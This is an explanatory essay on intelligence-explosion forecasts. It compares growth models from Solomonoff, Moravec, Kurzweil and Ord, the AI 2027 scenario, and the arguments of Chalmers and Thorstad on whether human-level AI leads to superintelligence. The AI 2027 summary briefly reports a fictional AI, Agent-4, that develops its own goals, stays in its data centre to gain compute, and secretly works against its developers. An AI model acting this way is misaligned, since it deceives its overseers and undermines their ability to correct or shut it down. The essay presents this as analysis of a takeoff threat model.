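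They disagreed less about the speed of growth than about who would share in it. Hanson, who wrote an essay called *Emulations Go Foom*, thought that software copies of human brains could make the world economy grow far faster than it ever has. But he expected the growth to be spread among many firms and countries. Farming and industry had both transformed the world without any single farm or factory taking it over. His best argument is that progress comes from a huge number of small improvements, made by specialists who buy from one another. A project that tried to do everything itself would miss out on nearly all the world's innovation, while one that traded would pass some of its gains to suppliers and customers and lose more to imitators.

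Yudkowsky's best argument is that the better tools of farming and industry made people richer without redesigning their brains. When an AI improves its own ability to find improvements, however, each gain goes back into the process that produced it, and this can happen inside one system faster than trade or imitation can spread the results. He also thought people would misjudge how close such a system was. In a passage Bostrom quotes, he says we place the "village idiot" and Einstein at opposite ends of the scale of intelligence, but on a scale that includes mice and chimpanzees they are almost at the same point. An AI could therefore look stupid for years and then pass both within about a month.

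Hanson's examples can't settle the matter because none includes a mind that redesigned itself. But Yudkowsky's argument requires more than a fast feedback loop. One system's own effort also has to outweigh the useful effort of everyone else, including other AI companies with their own loops. A participant in *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics* objected to Bostrom on this point, saying that promising projects routinely attract more effort but don't come to rival the rest of the world. Bostrom could cite the Manhattan Project, which brought a very large fraction of the world's best physicists to Los Alamos, but that took a government at war.

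The industry that has developed since 2008 looks more like Hanson's picture. Leading AI companies depend on the same few chip makers, hire one another's researchers and release comparable models within months of each other. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the value of a lead depends on the speed of growth. A six-month lead makes a company's AI about 19 per cent more capable than its rivals' if capability doubles every two years, but 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. Much therefore depends on whether rivals can copy a discovery before the leader has used it to make the next one.

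### The scenario of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* gives dates and numbers for such an explosion. Its team included Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Scott Alexander, a blogger who rewrote the text to make it livelier. The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose rivals start three to nine months behind. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research, and each model helps build the next.

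The scenario measures the effect with a "progress multiplier". At a multiplier of 10, OpenBrain makes ten weeks' worth of progress in algorithms every week, even after counting the time its experiments take. Better algorithms account for about half of AI progress. The other half comes from more computing power, which keeps growing at its normal rate, so a multiplier of 10 speeds up overall AI progress by only about five times.

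| Date in the story | Stage | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| **Early 2026** | Agent-1 helps staff write code | 1.5 |
| **January 2027** | Agent-2 nearly matches the best human research engineers | 3 |
| **March 2027** | Agent-3 codes better than any person; 200,000 copies run at once | 4 |
| **June 2027** | Most human staff can no longer contribute usefully | 10 |
| **August 2027** | AI surpasses people at all the intellectual work of AI research | 25 |
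| **September 2027** | 300,000 copies of Agent-4 think about 50 times as fast as people | 50 |
| **December 2027** | Superintelligence, in the version where the race continues | not stated |

In March, the copies of Agent-3 do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders, each sped up 30 times, yet algorithmic progress is only four times as fast as normal. Coding is one part of research, and extra coders contribute less and less when they share a limited number of computers for their experiments. The next gains come from what the scenario calls "research taste", the judgement to choose which experiments are worth running. OpenBrain trains it by having about a thousand copies work together on a research problem and scoring the results. If judgement proved much harder to train than coding, algorithmic progress in the scenario would stay near four times its normal speed for longer.

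The team dated the later milestones by estimating how long human researchers alone would take to get from one to the next, then adjusting for the speed-up from AI. A step that would take people four years takes about five months at a multiplier of 10, and one month at 50. This is a more usable form of Bostrom's relation, with the human-only estimate standing in for recalcitrance and the multiplier for optimization power. The team thought the pace of 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster. At the slow end, the nine months from Agent-3 to superintelligence would become almost four years.

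When *AI 2027* was published, its authors considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median dates were later, and they have revised them since. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander suggested reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed.

Nearly all of the self-improvement takes place inside OpenBrain's data centres. Some copies train with an internet connection, but the intelligence explosion doesn't depend on escape. Agent-4 develops its own goals but doesn't try to leave, because staying gives it computing power and the job of designing its successor. The outside world matters mainly as a source of more hardware. American officials draw up a plan to take over rival companies' data centres, which would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 per cent. The story splits into two endings in October 2027, after OpenBrain's researchers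 find signs that Agent-4 is working against them and argue for shutting it off.

One reason OpenBrain's leaders hesitate is that a Chinese competitor is only two months behind. Hanson might see this short lead as support for his view, especially since OpenBrain already has a fifth of the world's AI computing power and still has rivals. But at the multipliers the scenario assumes for August and September, two months would bring as much progress in algorithms as four to eight years at the ordinary pace.

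## Why does one forecast allow sixteen years and the other months?

Bostrom models progress as effort divided by resistance. If both depend on how capable the AI already is, the relation becomes a solvable equation. Kurzweil and the intelligence-explosion theorists differ mainly over one exponent in that equation, and a small change in it shortens sixteen years to four.

### One equation, four timetables

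Let A stand for the capability of AI. The simplest growth equation makes A rise at a rate proportional to some power of its present size:

dA/dt = kA^p

The left side is the speed of improvement. The constant k sets the general pace, and the *growth exponent* p determines how strongly each gain speeds up the next. When capability doubles, the speed of improvement is multiplied by 2^p.

If p is 0, the speed never changes and growth is linear, as in Benthall's example, where effort and resistance rise together. If p is between 0 and 1, better AI improves faster, but each doubling still takes longer than the one before. If p is 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. If p is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the intervals shrink so quickly that the curve reaches infinity at a definite date, which is called a finite-time singularity.

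Many models of an intelligence explosion predict growth that is faster than exponential, though people often describe it as "exponential". Exponential growth can still transform the world. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, gives the example of the early internet, which grew from 10,000 nodes to 20,000 in a year while only a few thousand scientists took any interest. Ten years later it grew from 10 million to 20 million in a year, with far greater consequences, but the doubling time was the same. In models with p above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before.

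Kurzweil predicts a billionfold rise in effective intelligence by 2045, which is about thirty doublings. If they are spread evenly over the sixteen years from 2029, each doubling takes 6.4 months. The comparison that follows keeps the first doubling at 6.4 months and changes only p.

Capability A grows at a rate proportional to A^p. To double, it must increase by A, which takes time proportional to A^(1−p). The next doubling starts from 2A, so it takes 2^(1−p) times as long. Adding the times for all thirty doublings gives the total.

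| Growth exponent p | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for all thirty | Length of the thirtieth |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.8** | 15% longer | about 226 years | 30 years |
| **1** | the same | 16 years | 6.4 months |
| **1.2** | 13% shorter | 49 months | 3.5 days |
| **2** | 50% shorter | 13 months | 0.03 seconds |

The first three rows would be hard to tell apart from the first two doublings alone, because the second doubling would take 7.4, 6.4 or 5.6 months. Yet the totals range from four years to more than two centuries.

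How far p is from 1 matters much more than whether the curve eventually reaches infinity. At p = 1.01 the curve has a finite-time singularity, but it is 77 years away, and the billionfold rise takes fourteen and a half years, only slightly less than Kurzweil's sixteen. The last column of the bottom row gives a doubling time of three hundredths of a second. No laboratory could double the capability of its AI that fast, so a real process would have to depart from that curve well before the end.

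### Why the exponent might exceed 1

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how recent models arrive at an exponent above 1. They start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe how research produces new technology:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate, so doubling their number produces less than twice the results. The exponent β is above 0 because researchers find the easy ideas first, and later ones are harder to find. Since A has an exponent below 1, technology grows more slowly than exponentially if L stays fixed. On Jones's account, technology has grown exponentially because the population did.

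AI changes the equation by making researchers out of technology. Let A measure how efficiently AI software uses computers, and suppose the software can do research as well as a person. Software that is twice as efficient then runs twice as many artificial researchers on the same machines. With C for the amount of computing power, L equals C × A, and the equation becomes:

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

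If C stays constant, this is the growth equation with p = 1 + λ − β. The exponent exceeds 1 whenever λ is larger than β, meaning the benefit of extra researchers outweighs the growing difficulty of the problems. For example, if λ is 0.8 and β is 0.6, p is 1.2 and the table gives 49 months. Estimates of the return to research (the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles) are attempts to find out whether the real exponent is above or below 1.

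Ord points out that this is a model of a "labour explosion" more than an intelligence explosion, since it describes a growing number of researchers who never get smarter. He regards it as a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

Human population growth is one historical case of growth with an exponent near 2. In *Doomsday* (1960), von Foerster, Mora and Amiot calculated that if the population kept growing as it had for two thousand years, it would approach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Time magazine reported that von Foerster did not really believe this would happen. The curve has the form N = C/(T − t), where N is the population, C is a constant, t is the time and T is the date in 2026. A population on this curve grows at a rate proportional to its own square.

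In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg (2009) describes a mechanism the economist Michael Kremer proposed for this pattern. More people have more ideas, better technology feeds more people, and so each increase in population speeds up the next. Population growth followed the curve closely until about 1970, then fell below it. Yakovenko (2025) re-examined twelve thousand years of data in *Imminent Peak of World Population and CO2 Emissions* and found that growth entered this pattern only around 1700, on a curve that reaches a singularity in 2030.

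The human population followed such a curve for more than two centuries, then left it while still in the billions. This shows that growth with p above 1 is possible and that it can stop far short of infinity. The growth slowed because prosperity stopped producing larger families. Software doesn't depend on anyone's decision to have children, so its growth wouldn't slow for that reason. Sandberg concludes that extremely rapid growth would become likely if minds, or their skills, could be copied.

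### Solomonoff's model and Moravec's refinement

Ray Solomonoff, an American AI researcher, applied this mathematics to AI more than forty years ago. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, starts from a point where machines can do research about as well as individual people but have so far added little to the number of computer scientists. Let c be the size of the whole computer science community, human and artificial, as a multiple of the human community, so that it starts from 1. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also starting from 1. R is the rate of spending on new artificial scientists. Then:

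dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = ac

By the first equation, the community grows as fast as money can buy computing power. By the second, computing gets cheaper at a rate proportional to the size of the community, because computer scientists are the ones who make it cheaper. Solomonoff chose the constant a so that a community of fixed size would double computing power per dollar every four years. Combining the equations gives:

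dc/dt = a(c² − 1)/2 + R

Because of the squared term, this behaves like the p = 2 case once c is large, so c reaches infinity in a finite time for any positive rate of spending.

At R = 1, a year's spending at the starting prices would buy machines equal to all the human computer scientists, and Solomonoff's equation reaches infinity after about four and a half years. At a tenth of that spending it takes eleven years, and at a hundredth more than twenty-one, which is longer than Kurzweil's sixteen even though the exponent is 2. At the lowest level of spending, the community takes about fifteen years to double for the first time, and all the remaining growth takes only six more. An exponent above 1 therefore guarantees that growth accelerates, but not that the takeoff happens within months.

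Solomonoff considered the middle case the most realistic. He took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down near that point, but he thought hundredfold growth within the eleven years was very likely. His equation reaches that size about six weeks before the infinity, so this forecast depends very little on the part of the curve that cannot be real. He compared the result to receiving a century of inventions in a single year, from relativity and the aeroplane to the laser and the digital computer.

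In Ord's simpler version of the model, AI takes over all the work of making computers faster. Each doubling of computer speed also doubles the speed of the artificial researchers, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first doubling takes two years, all of them together take four.

The roboticist Hans Moravec added human researchers who keep working at a steady pace while computers contribute more and more. In Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, knowledge W determines computer speed V through V = e^W, and research adds to knowledge at the rate:

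dW/dt = 1 + V

The 1 represents the human contribution. While V is small, people do nearly all the work and computer speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. Three ordinary doubling times before the singularity, computers are only about 14 per cent faster than the exponential trend would make them. One doubling time before it, computers contribute as much as people do. If computer speed normally doubled every two years, it would become infinite in the model two years after computers matched the human contribution, following decades of apparently steady growth.

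This weakens one argument for Kurzweil's timetable. Moravec's equation also produces exponential growth before the machines take over the research, so a long exponential record can't show that growth will remain exponential afterwards. The equation doesn't make an explosion likely either, since it assumes that every addition to knowledge multiplies computer speed by the same factor. Moravec called this assumption "surely too optimistic", because new discoveries often make old ones obsolete instead of adding to them.

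He therefore looked for the weakest assumption that still gave a singularity. As Ord describes the result, a singularity does not require computers to double in speed with each generation. Suppose the first generation takes a year, and the time for each later one shrinks in proportion to the speed of the machines. If the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first, the generations take a year, a quarter of a year, a ninth and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into less than twenty months. If the nth is only n times as fast, they take a year, half a year, a third and so on, and the total grows without limit.

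### Kurzweil's double exponential

Kurzweil knew that an exponent above 1 leads to infinity, and he rejected it for that reason. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book, he writes that it is "hard to imagine infinite knowledge" when matter and energy appear to be finite. He preferred an equation in which the extra push comes from a logarithm. In its simplest form it is:

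dA/dt = kA log A

Kurzweil justified the logarithm by comparing knowledge to a network. If the internet doubles in size, it becomes more valuable to each user, but not twice as valuable. He estimated that its value to each user grows as the logarithm of the number of users, which makes the value of the whole network proportional to n log n. Robert Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, had proposed n², which Kurzweil thought was too high. Of the two, only growth proportional to n² ends in a mathematical singularity.

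Kurzweil's equation gives his "double" exponential, which never reaches infinity, but a small change to the equation would produce growth that does. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, worked through a series of such equations and found that squaring the logarithm is enough to restore the singularity.

Ord gives the general test. If capability grows at a speed f(A), the time needed to climb a short distance is that distance divided by f(A), and the time needed to reach infinity is the sum of all those short times:

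t* = ∫ dA / f(A)

If the total time is finite, the curve has a singularity. With f(A) = A², the later steps take so little time that the total is finite, but with f(A) = A log A, it is infinite. Growth can therefore be faster than exponential without leading to a singularity. The equation with a single power of A cannot represent this case.

Over this period, however, Kurzweil's double exponential hardly differs from a plain one. In the appendix, he fits it to computing prices and projects that 1,000 dollars will buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second around 2023 and 10²⁶ around 2049. The growth rate on that curve takes about 57 years to double, so the doubling time for computing power per dollar shrinks only from about ten months in 2029 to eight in 2045. The worked example simplifies the curve by spreading thirty doublings evenly over those sixteen years. The curve itself gives 21 doublings of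 price-performance and leaves the rest of the billionfold rise to other causes, such as bigger budgets. The simplification doesn't distort Kurzweil's timetable much, since nothing in his curve would compress sixteen years into months.

Sandberg identifies a weak point in Kurzweil's derivation of the double exponential. Kurzweil first obtained it by assuming that spending on computers grows exponentially regardless of what happens to knowledge. It isn't clear why spending would be independent of knowledge, since better computers make the economy richer and attract more investment, as Kurzweil himself says when he explains why technical progress accelerates. If spending responds to knowledge even slightly, the exponent rises above 1 and the equation has a finite-time singularity.

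The finiteness of matter and energy does not answer this objection to the double exponential, because it shows only that a curve with p above 1 must fail before it reaches infinity, not that it fails early. In physics, equations with singularities work well until close to the singular point, and Sandberg argues that people should judge a growth model by how well it fits the past and present, not by its behaviour at infinity. On that test Kurzweil had some support in 2005, when his price data seemed to curve upwards, but the nearly constant doubling time since then has removed much of it.

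### What changes when every round takes time

In all these equations improvement is continuous, so each tiny gain in capability immediately helps to produce the next. But AI research proceeds in rounds. A company designs a model, trains it, tests it and only then uses it to help develop its successor. Ord compares this with a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to cross that distance, so the howl grows in steps. Those steps are too short to notice, but the steps in AI research may last months.

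He calls the length of one round the *generation time*, and his main result is that no singularity is possible while it stays fixed, however large the gains. Suppose an AI starts with a capability of 1 and each round adds the square of its present capability. It goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42, 1,806, about 3.3 million and over ten trillion. This growth is phenomenal, but every number in the series is finite, and each increase takes a full round. At six months a round, the AI passes a billion times its starting capability at the end of the third year. The continuous version, dA/dt = A² with the same starting pace, would reach infinity after six months.

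Growth in discrete rounds therefore has a singularity if and only if it meets two conditions. The generation times must shrink so fast that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period. Ord calls this the *Zeno condition*, after the Greek philosopher who argued that a runner must cover infinitely many ever-shorter distances to finish a race. The gains must also add up without limit, which Ord calls the *boundlessness condition*.

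Generation times can shrink towards zero and still fail the Zeno condition. If the first round takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, a thousand rounds take seven and a half years and a million take more than fourteen. The total grows without limit, so infinitely many rounds cannot fit into a finite period. Ord shows that in this case capability stays finite at every date even if each round multiplies it by 2^A, which is far faster growth than in the example above.

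The boundlessness condition fails when the gains shrink too fast. An AI with a capability of 100 might gain 50 points in its first round, 25 in its second and 12.5 in its third, while each round takes half as long as the last. It would complete infinitely many rounds in a finite time without ever reaching 200. If it instead gained one point every round, with the rounds still halving in length, its capability would grow without limit in that same time. So a singularity depends far more on how quickly the rounds shorten than on how much the AI gains in each one.

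Actual generation times surely have a minimum, which rules out a literal singularity. Hardly anyone expected one, though, and the example with fixed rounds of six months still took only three years to produce a billionfold rise. But a minimum narrows the gap between the forecasts. Suppose each round in the first table doubles capability and no round can take less than a month. At p = 2 the billionfold rise then takes 38 months instead of 13, because all but the first three doublings would otherwise take less than a month. At p = 1.2 it takes 58 months instead of 49. If the shortest possible round is a week, the figure at p = 2 is 18 months. A forecast of a takeoff in months therefore depends on how briefly a model can train and an experiment can run, as well as on the exponent.

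Ord's result also limits what anyone can learn from the early stages of an explosion. If capability grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after, and the pattern continued, growth would remain finite at every date, even though the first months would look like the start of a singularity. Whether a singularity occurs depends on the whole curve, and a curve that has risen slowly can still speed up later. Ord therefore treats an exponent measured over a short stretch as limited evidence, and suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times.

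### From acceleration to a plateau

Ord expects the generation time to reach its minimum before capability reaches its own limit. If each round continues to improve AI by a similar percentage, the explosion passes through four phases:

- At the start, people do the research, and capability grows exponentially at human speed.
- AI then takes over more and more of the work and shortens the rounds. The growth rate climbs, so in this phase growth is faster than exponential.
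- When the rounds can get no shorter, the growth rate stops climbing. Capability grows exponentially again, but at machine speed.
- Finally, improvements become harder to find and the curve flattens into a plateau.

The intelligence explosion proper is the second phase, and an equation with p above 1 might describe that phase well but not the others. How much faster the third phase is than the first depends on how far automation can shorten a round. Ord notes that some loops, such as an AI rewriting the software tools that surround it, take only seconds, but these improve only a small part of the system and soon run out of gains. A better method for the main stage of training takes months to develop and test. A successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. Automation can shorten each of these considerably, but each probably has its own minimum length.

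Sandberg reports a finding by Robin Hanson that resembles Ord's phases. Hanson fitted curves to estimates of world output over the past two million years, and a few successive exponentials fitted better than a curve heading for a singularity. Output doubled about every 224,000 years under hunting, 909 years under farming and 6.3 years under industry. Each transition took less time than one doubling under the old regime. The estimates for early periods are very rough and three regimes are a small sample, but they do at least show that growth can accelerate abruptly and then settle at a new, steady rate.

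The level at which AI progress would plateau is a separate question from how fast it would get there. Ord lists several possible ceilings. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, and it could not predict chaotic systems far ahead. The resources of the solar system impose another limit, and expansion beyond it would be slow. Sandberg calculates that the volume of space a civilisation can reach grows only with the cube of time, because nothing travels faster than light. Growth that depends on physical resources must therefore eventually fall behind any exponential. Other ceilings are much lower. Silicon chips and neural networks may have limits well below what physics allows, and training data contain little about some subjects. An explosion could also stop early because the AI that started it had a defect it couldn't repair.

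A low ceiling would make the growth exponent almost irrelevant. If AI could improve only tenfold beyond human level, the three or so doublings required would take about nineteen months at p = 1 and eleven at p = 2. A lower exponent would not make the change manageable either. Ord observes that if automation made AI research ten times as fast and then never accelerated it further, each year would still bring a decade of progress.

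### The same progress on different scales

Every exponent so far depends on the scale used to measure capability, and no natural scale exists. For example, the Elo ratings of chess engines have risen roughly linearly. But Ord points out that Elo is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, the odds of beating a given opponent. An engine that gains 100 Elo points a year multiplies its odds by about 1.8 each year. The same progress is therefore linear in Elo points, which makes p in the growth equation 0, and exponential in odds, which makes p 1.

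The sixteen-year example also depends on this choice of scale. Kurzweil's billionfold increase is in calculations per second, and nobody has shown that it would produce a billionfold increase in intelligence, or what such an increase would mean. On a scale where each doubling of computing power adds one point, his thirty doublings are a steady rise of thirty points.

Ord finds that the choice of scale affects the shape of a growth curve more than it affects whether the curve has a singularity. If a quantity grows beyond every limit by a certain date, so does its logarithm. But a singularity can disappear on a scale that is bounded at one end. If an AI becomes so reliable at a task that the average time between its mistakes rises to infinity, its percentage of correct answers only rises to 100. Physicists call this kind of infinity a *coordinate singularity*, because it comes from the way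 they measure something and not from the thing itself.

The best-known measure of AI progress has the same property. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates how long a task a model can complete half the time, measured by the hours a skilled person would need. These time horizons have grown exponentially, or perhaps faster. But Ord argues that a system with an infinite time horizon would only be perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer work in METR's tests. It might still be poor at learning from experience or inventing anything new. Accelerating growth in time horizons is therefore not by itself evidence of an intelligence explosion.

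The choice of scale also affects how sudden a takeoff appears. In a model that Sandberg bases on Yudkowsky's argument about the village idiot and Einstein, machine intelligence grows linearly, with no feedback. It still seems to pass through the human range suddenly, because people barely notice differences among systems far below their own level. A fast takeoff can happen without p above 1 if superintelligence is close enough to human level.

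Nobody knows how many doublings, of anything measurable, separate human-level AI from superintelligence. If it takes thirty, the length of the takeoff depends almost entirely on the exponent p. If it takes ten and the first doubling takes 6.4 months, the takeoff lasts just over five years at p = 1 and just over three at p = 1.2. If it takes five, with the same first doubling, the takeoff lasts 32 months at p = 1 and 25 months at p = 1.2. In that case, even steady exponential growth (p = 1) starting in January 2029 would produce superintelligence before the end of 2031, without an intelligence explosion.

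## Does superintelligence follow from human-level AI?

The growth equations show how fast AI would improve if each system made the next one better by a given amount, but not whether this would happen. Good thought it would, because an ultraintelligent machine would be a better designer than the people who built it. It could therefore design a machine better than itself, and the same reasoning would apply to its successor.

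Good's argument has two gaps. He starts with a machine that is already better than everyone, whereas human-level AI is only about as good as people, and a "better" machine might be only slightly better. The philosopher David Chalmers filled both gaps with explicit premises, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false.

### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguishes three levels of machine. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average person. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++", his name for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument then runs:

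1. People will build AI within centuries.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow within decades.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow within decades.

Each premise holds only in the absence of *defeaters*, meaning anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Nuclear war, a ban, or a loss of interest would each be a defeater. The argument therefore concludes that superintelligence will come unless something prevents it. Chalmers thought that unwillingness or deliberate prevention was more likely to stop it than any limit on intelligence. When he discussed this at West Point, the cadets and staff doubted that the American government would block the research, because a foreign power might then get there first.

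Chalmers offers two arguments that people will build AI. The first is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have some, should be able to do it faster. The evolutionary argument is weaker. Intelligence may be an extraordinarily rare accident even though it happened on Earth, because anyone able to think about the odds must live somewhere it has happened. In a 2012 reply to his critics, Chalmers accepted that such doubts limited the evolutionary argument to a secondary role.

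The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people build the AI. Chalmers calls a method *extendible* if its users can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but it is not extendible, because parents cannot easily improve the process to get more intelligent children. Brain emulation is not extendible either, because a more exact copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning is extendible, because its users can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Companies now build their most capable AI this way, so the premise that AI will lead to AI+ looks stronger than it did in 2010. Anyone who denies it has to hold that human ability happens to lie at a limit, either of what is possible or of what people can build.

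### The proportionality thesis

The step from AI+ to AI++ is much harder to justify, because AI+ might be only slightly better than the best human mind. Chalmers argues that if every system can create a successor that is more intelligent by at least some fixed ratio, enough generations will reach any level of intelligence. This requires his *proportionality thesis*, that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Under this thesis, a system that is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer can design one that is 10 per cent more intelligent than itself.

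Suppose that superintelligence means 100 times the intelligence of the first AI+. If each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, the 49th generation passes that level. If returns diminish and the gain halves each time, from 10 per cent to 5 per cent to 2.5 per cent and so on, the total improvement never exceeds about 21 per cent. If each gain is nine-tenths of the one before, intelligence never exceeds about 2.7 times the starting level. In all three cases every machine designs a better machine, as Good expected, but only the steady gain leads to superintelligence.

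The thesis also doesn't specify how long each generation takes. Forty-nine generations would take 98 years at two years each, or 24.5 years at six months each. Chalmers gets "within decades" by adding the premise that AI+ will run on much faster hardware than the human brain and so finish its design work sooner.

Chalmers defends the thesis by comparing people. The difference between Alan Turing and an average person is small on the scale that runs from mice to superintelligence, yet Turing helped to invent the computer and the average person would have designed nothing of importance. This shows that small differences in ability can produce large differences in results, but not that the results include a better designer, since Turing's computers did not produce a designer more capable than he was. Chalmers also points out that the thesis need only hold for one kind of AI that people can build,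 and for as many generations as superintelligence requires.

Chalmers also restates the argument with two capacities, so that it doesn't depend on intelligence being a single quantity. The first, such as programming ability, has to amplify itself, as when better programmers build still better programmers. The second is something people care about, such as the ability to do science, and it has to rise along with the first. One objection is that an AI might become superb at programming and remain a poor diplomat. Chalmers replies that it would only have to be good at building diplomats, which is a weaker requirement but still a substantial one.

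A teacher at one of Chalmers's talks in Berkeley suggested a parody of Good's argument. Define a superteacher as someone who surpasses every existing teacher. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, leading to a "teaching explosion" that nobody actually expects. As Chalmers says, a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better, and the capacity of the human brain limits what any teacher can achieve. AI differs in that designers can enlarge or replace the "brain" they work on, but the parody has the same form as Good's argument, so that form alone can't establish the conclusion. Twenty-six articles responded to Chalmers's paper, and he was mildly disappointed that none concentrated on the proportionality thesis, since he thought the prospects for a full singularity "may turn largely on" it.

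### Superintelligence by numbers

Another argument does not depend on the thesis. A company with one human-level AI can run a million copies of it, and together they may be superintelligent even if no copy is smarter than a person.

In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon made an early argument that a machine with human-level ability would surpass people, because its owners could copy it, give it more hardware and edit its code. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected hundreds of millions of copies of such a machine to automate AI research. He expected them to compress a decade of progress in algorithms, at least a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency, into a year or less.

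*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), takes the argument seriously. It defines superintelligence as a system that can reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. This threshold is more practical than Chalmers's comparison with a mouse, and a large enough workforce of AI copies could conceivably pass it.

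They estimate that *effective compute*, the amount of hardware combined with the efficiency of the software, grows about tenfold a year. Each year, computing power per dollar grows 1.5-fold, spending 2.5-fold and algorithmic efficiency threefold, for a combined increase of about 11-fold. At tenfold a year, effective compute would grow ten-billionfold in ten years, enough to run ten billion copies of an AI, more than the number of people alive, for every copy running today. If spending stopped growing, the cost of running a given AI would still fall at least fourfold a year, or about a millionfold in ten years. The estimate assumes that developers don't use the gains to run larger models that cost more.

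Copies could also think faster. Chalmers imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years, and thinks it would be at least as far above people as people are above dogs. That would require thinking about 160 million times as fast as a person, well beyond even Bostrom's ratio of ten million between the speeds of microprocessors and neurons. *AI 2027* gives its most advanced researchers a 50-fold speed, at which five years of thought would take about five weeks. But the Manhattan Project also had to build factories and produce nuclear material, which faster physicists could not have done in five weeks.

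How much a crowd can achieve depends on its members and on the work. Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" for a system that matches the median person on most intellectual tasks, and a million average people do not add up to a great physicist. The argument is much stronger if human-level AI does nearly all intellectual work as well as specialists do. Even then, human organisations benefit greatly from the variety of their members, while copies of one model are likely to share its blind spots. Genewein's team thinks that today's groups of AI agents gain mostly from working in parallel and less from specialisation, and leaves open how far copies of a single model can complement one another.

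### Do better researchers find harder problems?

The philosopher David Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, disputes the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become many times more intelligent than people. He calls the growth assumptions behind this claim "scientifically implausible", partly because ideas get harder to find, as Jones's equation also assumes. He argues that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom has overcome the case for doubt. If he is right, superintelligence might still arrive slowly.

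The best-known evidence comes from the economist Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors. They estimated in 2020 that keeping up Moore's law took about 18 times as many researchers as it had in the 1970s, as Genewein and colleagues report. The average researcher therefore contributed about an eighteenth as much to the pace of progress.

Genewein and colleagues reply that training 18 times as many people takes years, but a company might be able to start running 18 times as many artificial researchers within hours if it gave them priority on its computers, or within weeks if it had to install new computers. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, the company could run them at no extra cost after little more than a year. At the fourfold rate, which leaves out growth in spending, this would take about two years.

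This reply is partly right, but research would also get harder as the number of AI researchers grew. If AI made progress ten times as fast, it would also use up the easy ideas ten times as fast, so AI researchers would face within four years the same rise in difficulty that human researchers faced over forty.

Whether the growing difficulty of research rules out an intelligence explosion depends on how much the research achieves. If the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, it rises about a millionfold in forty years, or twenty doublings. Research effort had to double only a little more than four times to produce that rise. If chips had been able to do the research, and a chip with twice the transistors had done twice as much of it, their improvement would have covered the growing difficulty many times over.

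The comparison with chips shows why Bloom's finding doesn't settle the matter in Thorstad's favour. The finding establishes that research gets harder, which a believer in the intelligence explosion can accept. Thorstad's argument requires research to get harder faster than AI adds to the supply of it. The comparison has limits, because chips could not do the research and a transistor count is a poor measure of the ability to do it. AI software may also give a lower return than chips did.

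Thorstad is still right that Chalmers offers very little evidence for the proportionality thesis, which has to hold over dozens of generations of AI systems. Chalmers relies mainly on the thesis's intuitive plausibility and the example of Turing. A forecast of explosive growth needs measurements of AI research itself.

### Can one mind do it alone?

François Chollet, an AI researcher who devised the ARC tests of machine reasoning, objected in a 2017 essay that intelligence depends on its situation. He argued that a mind works through a particular body and environment, with knowledge and tools its civilisation has accumulated, so a better brain would achieve little by itself. In his view, civilisation improves as a whole, and no single machine can outpace it.

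Chalmers had already answered similar objections in 2012. He wrote that if intelligence needs a body and a culture, engineers can give an AI a robotic body and surround it with other intelligent systems. Language models have since made part of this reply more concrete. They start with much of what civilisation has accumulated, because they learn from an enormous stock of human writing and can use human software.

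But placing an AI in an environment doesn't make that environment change any faster. Chollet's objection is therefore stronger against a sudden explosion in medicine, where experiments are slow, than against one in AI software, where the relevant environment is mostly code, data and computers.

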